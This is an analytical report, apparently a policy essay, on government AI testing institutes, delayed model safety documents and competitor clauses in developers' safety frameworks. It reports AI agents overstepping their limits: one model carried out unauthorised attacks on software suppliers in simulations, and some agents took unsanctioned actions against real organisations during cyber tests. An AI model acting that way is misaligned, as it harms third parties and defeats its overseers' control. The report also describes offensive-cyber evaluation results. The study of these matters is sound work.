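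Britain's institute, UK AISI, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It gave V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each. It also gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By this measure the Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models from most of 2025 that the institute had tested.

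| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

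The same DeepSeek model is five or eight months behind depending on the test, so arguments based on "the lead" should specify which measure they use. UK AISI had less confidence in the simulated attack results because it used few simulations. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of them. The comparison also depends on price, since a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

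UK AISI described the gap as one between closed and open models, and did not mention China. It was worried that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so the gap is the time defenders have to prepare before criminals get similar tools without restrictions. On that view, a shrinking lead is a reason to speed up security work, whereas the China argument uses it to justify weaker safety practice.

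In its own assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July, CAISI (2026) reported that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But it appeared to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The hijacking test was tougher this time, because CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model.

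The two institutes then jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within a week of the model's release on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the strongest American models did in 20 cases on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

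### What happened to tests of American models

UK AISI's work suggests that security has not replaced safety, because the institute remains interested in American models and in dangers that don't involve a foreign enemy. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI found that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a test called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished it too, in two of ten attempts.

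These were tests of what a hacker could do with a model. In September, UK AISI published a finding about what a model does without being asked. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, and it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Agents exceeding their instructions are one of the oldest worries in AI safety, and the institute, which has "security" in its name, measured this behaviour in a leading American developer's model and published the result.

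The institute also reported a failure of its own. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking challenge on 28 July 2026, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

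CAISI's work on American models is harder to judge. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test models before and after release, and it renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and some tests can take place in classified settings. This gives CAISI deep access, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives only a total of more than 40 evaluations. It doesn't include the models' names, the results or what changed in the renegotiation.

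The public can read in detail about how DeepSeek's safeguards fail, but much less about what CAISI found in unreleased American models. Rivalry with China may explain some of this imbalance, since Lutnick clearly enjoyed announcing that DeepSeek trailed. Confidentiality may explain as much. Companies lend CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily and can stop, whereas CAISI can download GLM-5.2 without permission. But UK AISI also relies on companies' consent, and it still published its finding about Astra.

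Neither government gave staff or budget figures when it renamed its institute. Kyle claimed that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks. In the United States, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model before release, as was then planned. They noted that developers had released six models in one three-month period.

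### Whether China narrowed the institutes or kept them alive

The argument that rivalry with China narrowed the institutes' work rests mainly on CAISI. Its staff now spend time checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and tracking downloads of Kimi, time that a small office could have spent testing American models for dangers nobody has looked for yet. Its official mandate also includes defending American companies against foreign regulation, which is hard to reconcile with assessing those companies' products. But the subjects that both institutes visibly dropped or played down were bias and free expression. Britain dropped them without citing China, and the American right had wanted them dropped for domestic reasons.

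The opposite argument is that rivalry with China saved the American institute. Trump's officials had cancelled the executive order behind much of Biden's AI policy, and an office with "safety" in its name looked like the next target. On this view, they kept the office because they could use it to test adversaries' models. The timing fits, because Lutnick assigned that task in the same statement that renamed the office, and the Action Plan expanded the task within two months.

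The institute also had support from industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all told the White House in March 2025 that they wanted some form of federal testing. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact with the government, which is close to what the companies had requested. The British institute kept its work on catastrophic risks and its access to American models without ever being given competition with China as its mission. Rivalry with China probably made CAISI easier to defend inside an administration that disliked talk of safety, but industry support alone might have been enough to save it.

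## Late and thin safety documents at model launches

CAISI publishes little about the American models it tests, so outsiders learn about a new model's dangers mainly from its developer's system card. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each launched an important model or product without a system card. No law required these omissions and no official had requested them, so the launches are more direct evidence about safety practice than anything governments did that year.

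### What the companies had promised

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), besides promising safety frameworks, they agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also agreed to be open about how they assessed and limited risks, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They would also explain what part governments and other outsiders played in those assessments. OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed, but DeepSeek did not.

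The signatories set no deadline for these reports. They also limited the commitments to frontier models, which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that had not published a report could therefore dispute when it was due or whether the model was covered.

OpenAI and Google, but not xAI, had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each signatory would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The report would give the results of safety tests, including any results on dangerous capabilities that the company could responsibly disclose. It would also describe the model's limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and how well it withstood deliberate attack.

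OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) is an example of a full safety document. It describes deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and covers hidden instructions in web pages, forbidden content, privacy, running code, bias and invented facts. It also rates the agent "medium" on four larger dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's policy allowed a launch.

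### Four launches

OpenAI had launched deep research on 2 February 2025, 23 days before it published that card. Until then, customers could not know that the product was at the company's own limit. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* called the launch a breach of the spirit of the White House and Seoul promises. It also quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped describe the race to the bottom in 2019. He was sad that OpenAI had released neither a card nor a brief account of attempts to break the model's safeguards.

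OpenAI's defence was that only the document was late. It wrote in the card that it had conducted "rigorous safety testing" before it gave the product to anyone. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use deep research, and OpenAI published the card on the day it extended access to the $20 plan, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted. The petition *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card* said that OpenAI had promised the card only for that wider release, and asked whether the company assumed that Pro users posed no risk. The objection was reasonable, because a high price reduces the number of users but does little to keep out a determined criminal.

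Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House promise almost certainly applied to it. Earlier that month, Google had told the Trump administration that model cards were an industry norm. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

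Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that it lacked key results, such as what happened when testers tried to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished and held back the results until the general release. Only the first would mean that Google had cut its testing. Google's statement of 2 April points to the second, but outsiders had no independent evidence for it.

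Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a "preview" and that a detailed report would follow once the whole model family was generally available. But anyone could use the preview through Google's website for developers, and Google was offering the model to American college students. The risk depended more on how many people could use the model, and for what, than on how finished it was.

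Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The introduction to the updated card of 9 May omits that sentence. Google may simply have decided to put the results elsewhere, since it published a longer report in late June, about three months after the launch.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter about the delay, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name its outside testers along with the dates of their tests. Under these rules, Google could not have delayed a safety report by calling a model a "preview". Google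 said that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. It had avoided the question of UK AISI's involvement in April, and it still did not say whether UK AISI had tested the model before or after the launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released two days later, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's reason fits the definition of frontier AI in the Seoul commitments fairly well. It is weaker as a safety argument because, as Kahn and Nolan point out, OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the company's limit, and without new tests nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below it.

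A few results came out when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 for resisting jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on a harder academic test, where o3 did better. These scores measure how easily a user can get around the model's safeguards, but not how much harm the model could then help to cause, which is what tests of dangerous capabilities are for.

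xAI had the longest delay. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, days after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network. Willison noted that the new model had no card, and that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, complained that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models before release and recorded what they found, whereas xAI did not. Marks worked for a competitor and could not see inside xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism. His reply leaves open why xAI had published nothing.

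xAI's first model card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety work, called the card disappointing and the framework that came with it worse.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

These cases mostly concern publication, but the *Financial Times* reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had also shortened its testing (summarised in Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Eight people, including staff and outside testers, told the newspaper that they now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. For o3, some had less than a week.

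Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of the sources said that they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. They would have missed those capabilities in a one-week test. Testers in 2025 had better tools and a clearer idea of what to look for, so they could find more in a week than testers could in 2023, but probably not as much as the earlier testers could in two months.

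The sources also described less thorough testing. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to find out how far a determined user could push them towards dangerous uses such as biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done this only for older and weaker models. Some tests also used a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that OpenAI changed before release.

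OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In the published accounts of his reply, he did not dispute that testing time had shrunk.

OpenAI published a full system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the day it released them. In it, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement. So even the model that testers complained about most had a detailed card on time. A card shows what a company tested and found, but readers can't easily tell from it whether another month of testing would have found more.

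### No company blamed China

OpenAI and Google did not mention China in explaining the late or missing cards. OpenAI said that it had tested deep research before the launch and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google said that its report was coming and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a preview. Hendrycks's reply on behalf of xAI did not mention China either, though xAI said so little in public that the omission is less significant. Neither the British parliamentarians nor Google mentioned China in their exchange.

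The most important fact about these launches is that OpenAI and Google did not cite competition with China when journalists asked about missing documents, but argued that they were keeping their promises. A few weeks earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI had warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America, and Google had written of a global competition. The companies could have argued along the same lines that DeepSeek had signed nothing at Seoul and that writing reports would put them at a disadvantage.

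A company may not give its real reason, because saying that a model was tested and its documents are coming sounds better than admitting to a rush, whoever the rival is. But the critics didn't blame China either. Nolan and Kahn attributed the backsliding to rivalry among large technology companies and to the change of government in Washington. Bankston, as Kahn and Nolan reported, saw "a race to the bottom" among companies hurrying to release their models.

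Accounts of the *Financial Times* report conflict on whether Chinese competition was a factor. The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was hurrying to match. A ZDNET article, reposted as Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), says the sources blamed competition "especially" from open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also mentions DeepSeek, but as the writer's own comment. ZDNET probably added a similar comment and mixed it with what the sources had said. Even if the sources did name DeepSeek, they were describing a competitor for customers, not arguing that America had to test less to stay ahead of China.

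The launch dates offer another way to look for a Chinese influence.

| Launch in 2025 | Safety document | Recent American release | Recent Chinese release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, 2 February | 25 February (23 days) | Google's Deep Research, 11 December 2024 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 16 April (22 days) | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 27 February | Update to DeepSeek V3, 24 March |
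| GPT-4.1, 14 April | None | Meta's Llama 4, 5 April | Update to DeepSeek V3, 24 March |
| Grok 4, 9 July | 20 August (42 days) | General release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June | Update to DeepSeek R1, 28 May |

Deep research is the best candidate for a launch hurried by Chinese competition. OpenAI released it 13 days after R1 and six days after American shares fell. On the day of the fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would bring some releases forward. Competition from R1 may well have hurried the launch, which would help explain the missing system card. But Google had been selling a similar product under the same name since December, so OpenAI was also under pressure from an American competitor.

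The other dates are weaker evidence. DeepSeek updated V3 only one day before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to have prompted that launch. GPT-4.1 came nine days after Llama 4, but Willison reports that OpenAI had already been letting outsiders try it under a code name for about two weeks. Close dates prove little, because developers in both countries release models so often that nearly any launch follows a rival's by a few weeks.

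Competition from DeepSeek did not prevent American developers from publishing safety documents on time. Anthropic faced the same Chinese rivals as other American developers in the same months, and had asked Washington for tougher measures against them. It still published system cards on launch day for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 in May. OpenAI did the same for o3.

### Documents and scores in 2026

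By 2026 xAI, the company with the worst record, had changed its practice. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, gives methods and results for malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had already returned to fuller coverage in August 2025 with its card for GPT-5, which covered the smaller versions in an appendix. One of these was the successor to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that OpenAI had released alongside GPT-4.1 without a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists the company's cards with their dates. In a footnote there, Google explains that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", so it still seems to treat the experimental label as relevant to what it has to publish.

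The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores disclosure across the AI industry using 100 questions about how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Stanford University (2025) reported in December that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Some of this fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several questions harder and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The average across all thirteen companies was 40. If the four newcomers had averaged 20, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the newcomers alone would account for half of the fall. The index also covers subjects like training data and environmental impact, so a company could lose points without publishing any less about safety.

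According to Stanford HAI, the researchers concluded that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives that affect the whole industry. Fear of China would be such an incentive, at least for the American companies.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside reviewers grade each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The table compares the overall scores in the July 2025 edition with those in the 2026 edition, and adds the latest grade for sharing information.

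| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D− |

Six of the seven companies' scores rose slightly, while xAI's fell by almost half even though it had begun to publish system cards. The 2025 edition came out eight days after Grok 4, probably too soon for the reviewers to consider that launch. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so small differences mean little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the seven reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI, and that xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, a French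 company that received an F, objected that the method penalises open-weight models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much higher grades for information sharing than Z.ai and DeepSeek, and only xAI has the same grade as Z.ai. These grades are not evidence that American developers have fallen to the level of their Chinese rivals.

For documents at launch, 2025 looks more like a low point than the start of a decline. Embarrassment probably helped, and the law may have too, since California has required large developers to publish reports with new frontier models since January 2026. But publishing a system card on time does not give testers more time, and the evidence on testing is less encouraging. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing were putting pressure on the people who evaluate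 frontier models, while the models were becoming harder to measure. The OpenAI testers had made much the same complaint in April 2025.

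## Clauses that tie safeguards to what rivals do

A developer sets out in its safety framework how it must respond to the test results in its system cards. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all put competitor clauses in their frameworks, which allowed them to lower or omit safeguards in response to a rival's actions. If these companies expected to cite China as a reason for weaker safety practice, they would most likely have said so in these clauses.

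### From test result to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High biological capability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment.

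OpenAI then goes through these steps:

1. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. The biological questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Expert reviews and laboratory studies can supplement the automated tests.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, compares the scores with levels chosen in advance and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
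3. If the model has High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. If the model has Critical capability, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, and until it has worked out what those should be, it must "halt further development".
4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

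A promise of this kind is easy for a company to keep until a test comes out badly. The company then has to choose between an expensive delay and finding a reason to go ahead, which makes a competitor clause tempting.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause applies when another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

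- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

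OpenAI's clause refers only to "another frontier AI model developer", which could be Google or xAI as easily as DeepSeek. A month before publishing it, OpenAI had warned the White House about the Chinese Communist Party by name. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the clause under "shifts in the frontier landscape", also without mentioning China. There, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks really had changed before acting on the clause.

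Rivals' conduct can also matter in a second way under the framework. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same threshold and how well their makers protect them. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this judgement, so a careless release by a rival could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any public announcement.

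OpenAI was under pressure for other reasons when it published the framework on 15 April 2025. Four days earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported on OpenAI's shortened tests, and The Decoder also noted the timing. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card the day before the framework came out, and it released o3 the day after. The framework cites more frequent releases and a growing number of companies building frontier models as reasons for the update.

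Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark among the clause's critics. The same update made a more immediate cut by removing persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks, which Fortune described as a change from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. Two months earlier, OpenAI had rated its deep research tool for persuasion risk in the tool's system card. OpenAI justified the removal without citing rivals. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole.

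### Anthropic's policy, from a rogue state to any competitor

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). It also said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an emergency where "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only after consulting government authorities, and would make its case public as far as possible. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about a later version, reproduces the passage on emergencies.

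The "rogue state" clause is the only one discussed here that mentions a state as the rival. It is doubtful that the phrase refers to China, because American officials have mostly used it for countries like North Korea and Iran.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its emergency clause with a much broader footnote. It applied if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote dropped the duty to consult the authorities first. It also dropped the reference to a rogue state, so another US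 company could now trigger it.

Anthropic wrote the footnote three months before DeepSeek released R1, so the shock over R1 cannot explain it. The footnote was looser than the clause OpenAI published six months later, because the rival only had to be close to a threshold and Anthropic did not promise to remain the safer of the two. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to campaign for regulation. OpenAI had read Anthropic's policy, since it acknowledges in its framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI borrowed the clause, though it does not credit Anthropic with it.

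*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea behind the footnote but objects that the footnote blurs two situations. A developer that stays behind the frontier can reasonably say that it adds little risk, but one trying to beat a reckless rival may have to take large risks itself, so it shouldn't rely on that argument. The post also asks Anthropic to be blunter if it ever uses the footnote, for example by estimating how many people its models could be expected to kill each year.

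Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still contained both the footnote and the promise to pause. The promise committed Anthropic to stop training any model as capable as one that needed stronger security until that security was in place. The same version narrowed the security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. Anthropic argued, without citing competition, that so few employees could do this that it hardly affected the risks in question.

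### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes the problem as one of collective action. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

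Anthropic also wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did. The footnote in version 2.2 contradicts this, because it made an exception to the pledge for dangerous rivals, though Anthropic would have had to invoke it in a specific case and acknowledge the risk. Version 3.0 removed the general pledge, so the exception was no longer needed.

Anthropic's public explanations were about competitors in general. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its other reasons included its experience that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It also conceded that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate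 competitive and commercial priorities".

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, reports that Anthropic turned RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard meant to protect models from well-resourced thieves, into a recommendation for the industry. This fits poorly with fear of China as the motive for the change. A company worried mainly about China would have good reason to keep such a commitment, because a stolen model could help Chinese developers directly.

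GovAI also found that Anthropic was not lowering any safeguard already in use. Version 3.0 therefore weakened only a promise about future practice. It also added requirements that Anthropic publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its models. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review the reports.

These additions did not satisfy the blogger thezvi, who appreciated the honesty but thought, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments altogether. The company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, thezvi wrote, but "They decide what is a good argument." This is a serious weakness, because a company that badly wants to release a model will find its own argument persuasive, and an outside reviewer can criticise the argument but cannot stop the release.

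In an appendix, Anthropic sets out what it will do depending on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds them.
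- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay a model.

China matters differently in the first two cases, although Anthropic does not name it in either. In the first, the nearest competitor determines how long Anthropic would wait. If OpenAI is two months behind and DeepSeek eight, the promise expires because of OpenAI. In the second, a single developer near the frontier with poor safeguards, whether Chinese or American, would release Anthropic from the promise, even if every other rival had excellent ones.

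### Google DeepMind's version

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind made an argument similar to the one Anthropic would make a year later. It wrote that some protections lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers apply them, and that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The passage does not mention China or authoritarian states. The clause gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's does because, unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change or to stay safer than its rivals. Semafor reported in early 2026 that the chief executives of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

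| Policy | Whose conduct matters | What the company may do | State mentioned as a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless "bad actor" close to causing catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | A "rogue state", as an example |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Any frontier developer | Lower its safeguards | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers in the field | Leave out some protections | None |
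| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any frontier developer | Lower its safeguards, on conditions | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Any competitor | Continue without pausing, except in the cases it lists | None |

### Arguments for and against the clauses

The simplest argument for OpenAI's clause, headed "Marginal risk", is that what matters is how much risk a company adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose a developer has released a model that will explain how to make a dangerous virus. Anyone who wants the instructions can use that model, so strict safeguards at another company will stop few attackers. Those safeguards will still annoy legitimate biologists and may send customers to the careless rival.

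This reasoning works best for misuse, where an attacker can choose the weakest model, and badly for a model that acts against its own operators. If two companies each run a two percent risk of losing control of a system, the second company's risk adds to the first's, and the chance of at least one failure is almost four percent. Anthropic's old footnote and OpenAI's clause do not distinguish between these two kinds of danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to keep its clause from applying to loss of control, unless the company dismisses two percent as small because a rival's figure is ten.

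Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone would lose customers, influence and access to the most advanced models for its safety research, while somebody else built the dangerous system anyway. This assumes that the remaining developers would carry on as before. They might, but a visible pause by a leading company could also prompt governments to act, and in the formal racing model fewer competitors usually means more caution. The argument also depends on the careful developer staying careful, which becomes harder to rely on as more of its commitments depend on what its rivals do.

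The main objection to competitor clauses is that if every developer has one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic feared that a lone pause would have the same result, but matching clauses could produce it without anyone pausing. Each company could reasonably defend its decision by pointing to another company as the cause.

One possible reply comes from the economics of price matching. A shop has less reason to cut its prices if its rivals will match the cut at once. Likewise, a developer gains less by loosening its safeguards if it expects rivals to loosen theirs in response. But this deterrent requires a fast and certain response, and OpenAI wrote that it "could" adjust and would have to investigate first. A developer that loosened its safeguards to save money would also save it whatever its rivals did.

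Companies could avoid much of the problem by agreeing to stop together. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists a shared pause at agreed safety thresholds as one way AI companies could cooperate. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel restricting output, and Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law could deter them even where cooperation would clearly help. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on this. Until companies know what they may agree on, it is legally safer for each to write its own clause than to make promises to the others.

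### One release and three developers

Three hypothetical developers, Ash, Elm and Oak, have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their safeguards block 90, 95 and 99 percent of attackers' requests, respectively. Each company's framework contains a simple competitor clause that allows it to match the safeguards of any rival with a comparable model. Ash, which is short of money, releases a model whose safeguards block only 70 percent. Elm reasons that attackers can now go to Ash, and lowers its safeguards to the same level. Oak does the same because both its rivals now block only 70 percent.

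| Stage | Ash | Elm | Oak | Chance that an attacker who tries each model once gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 90% | 95% | 99% | 15% |
| Ash releases its model | 70% | 95% | 99% | 34% |
| Elm matches Ash | 70% | 70% | 99% | 51% |
| Oak matches both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% |

The last column assumes that the safeguards fail independently. After Elm's cut, for example, the chance that all three models refuse is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.99, or about 49 percent, so the attacker succeeds 51 percent of the time. If instead every request that gets past Elm or Oak would also have got past Ash, the attacker's chance stays at 30 percent from Ash's release onwards, and Elm and Oak are right that they add no risk. Real safeguards probably fall between these two cases.

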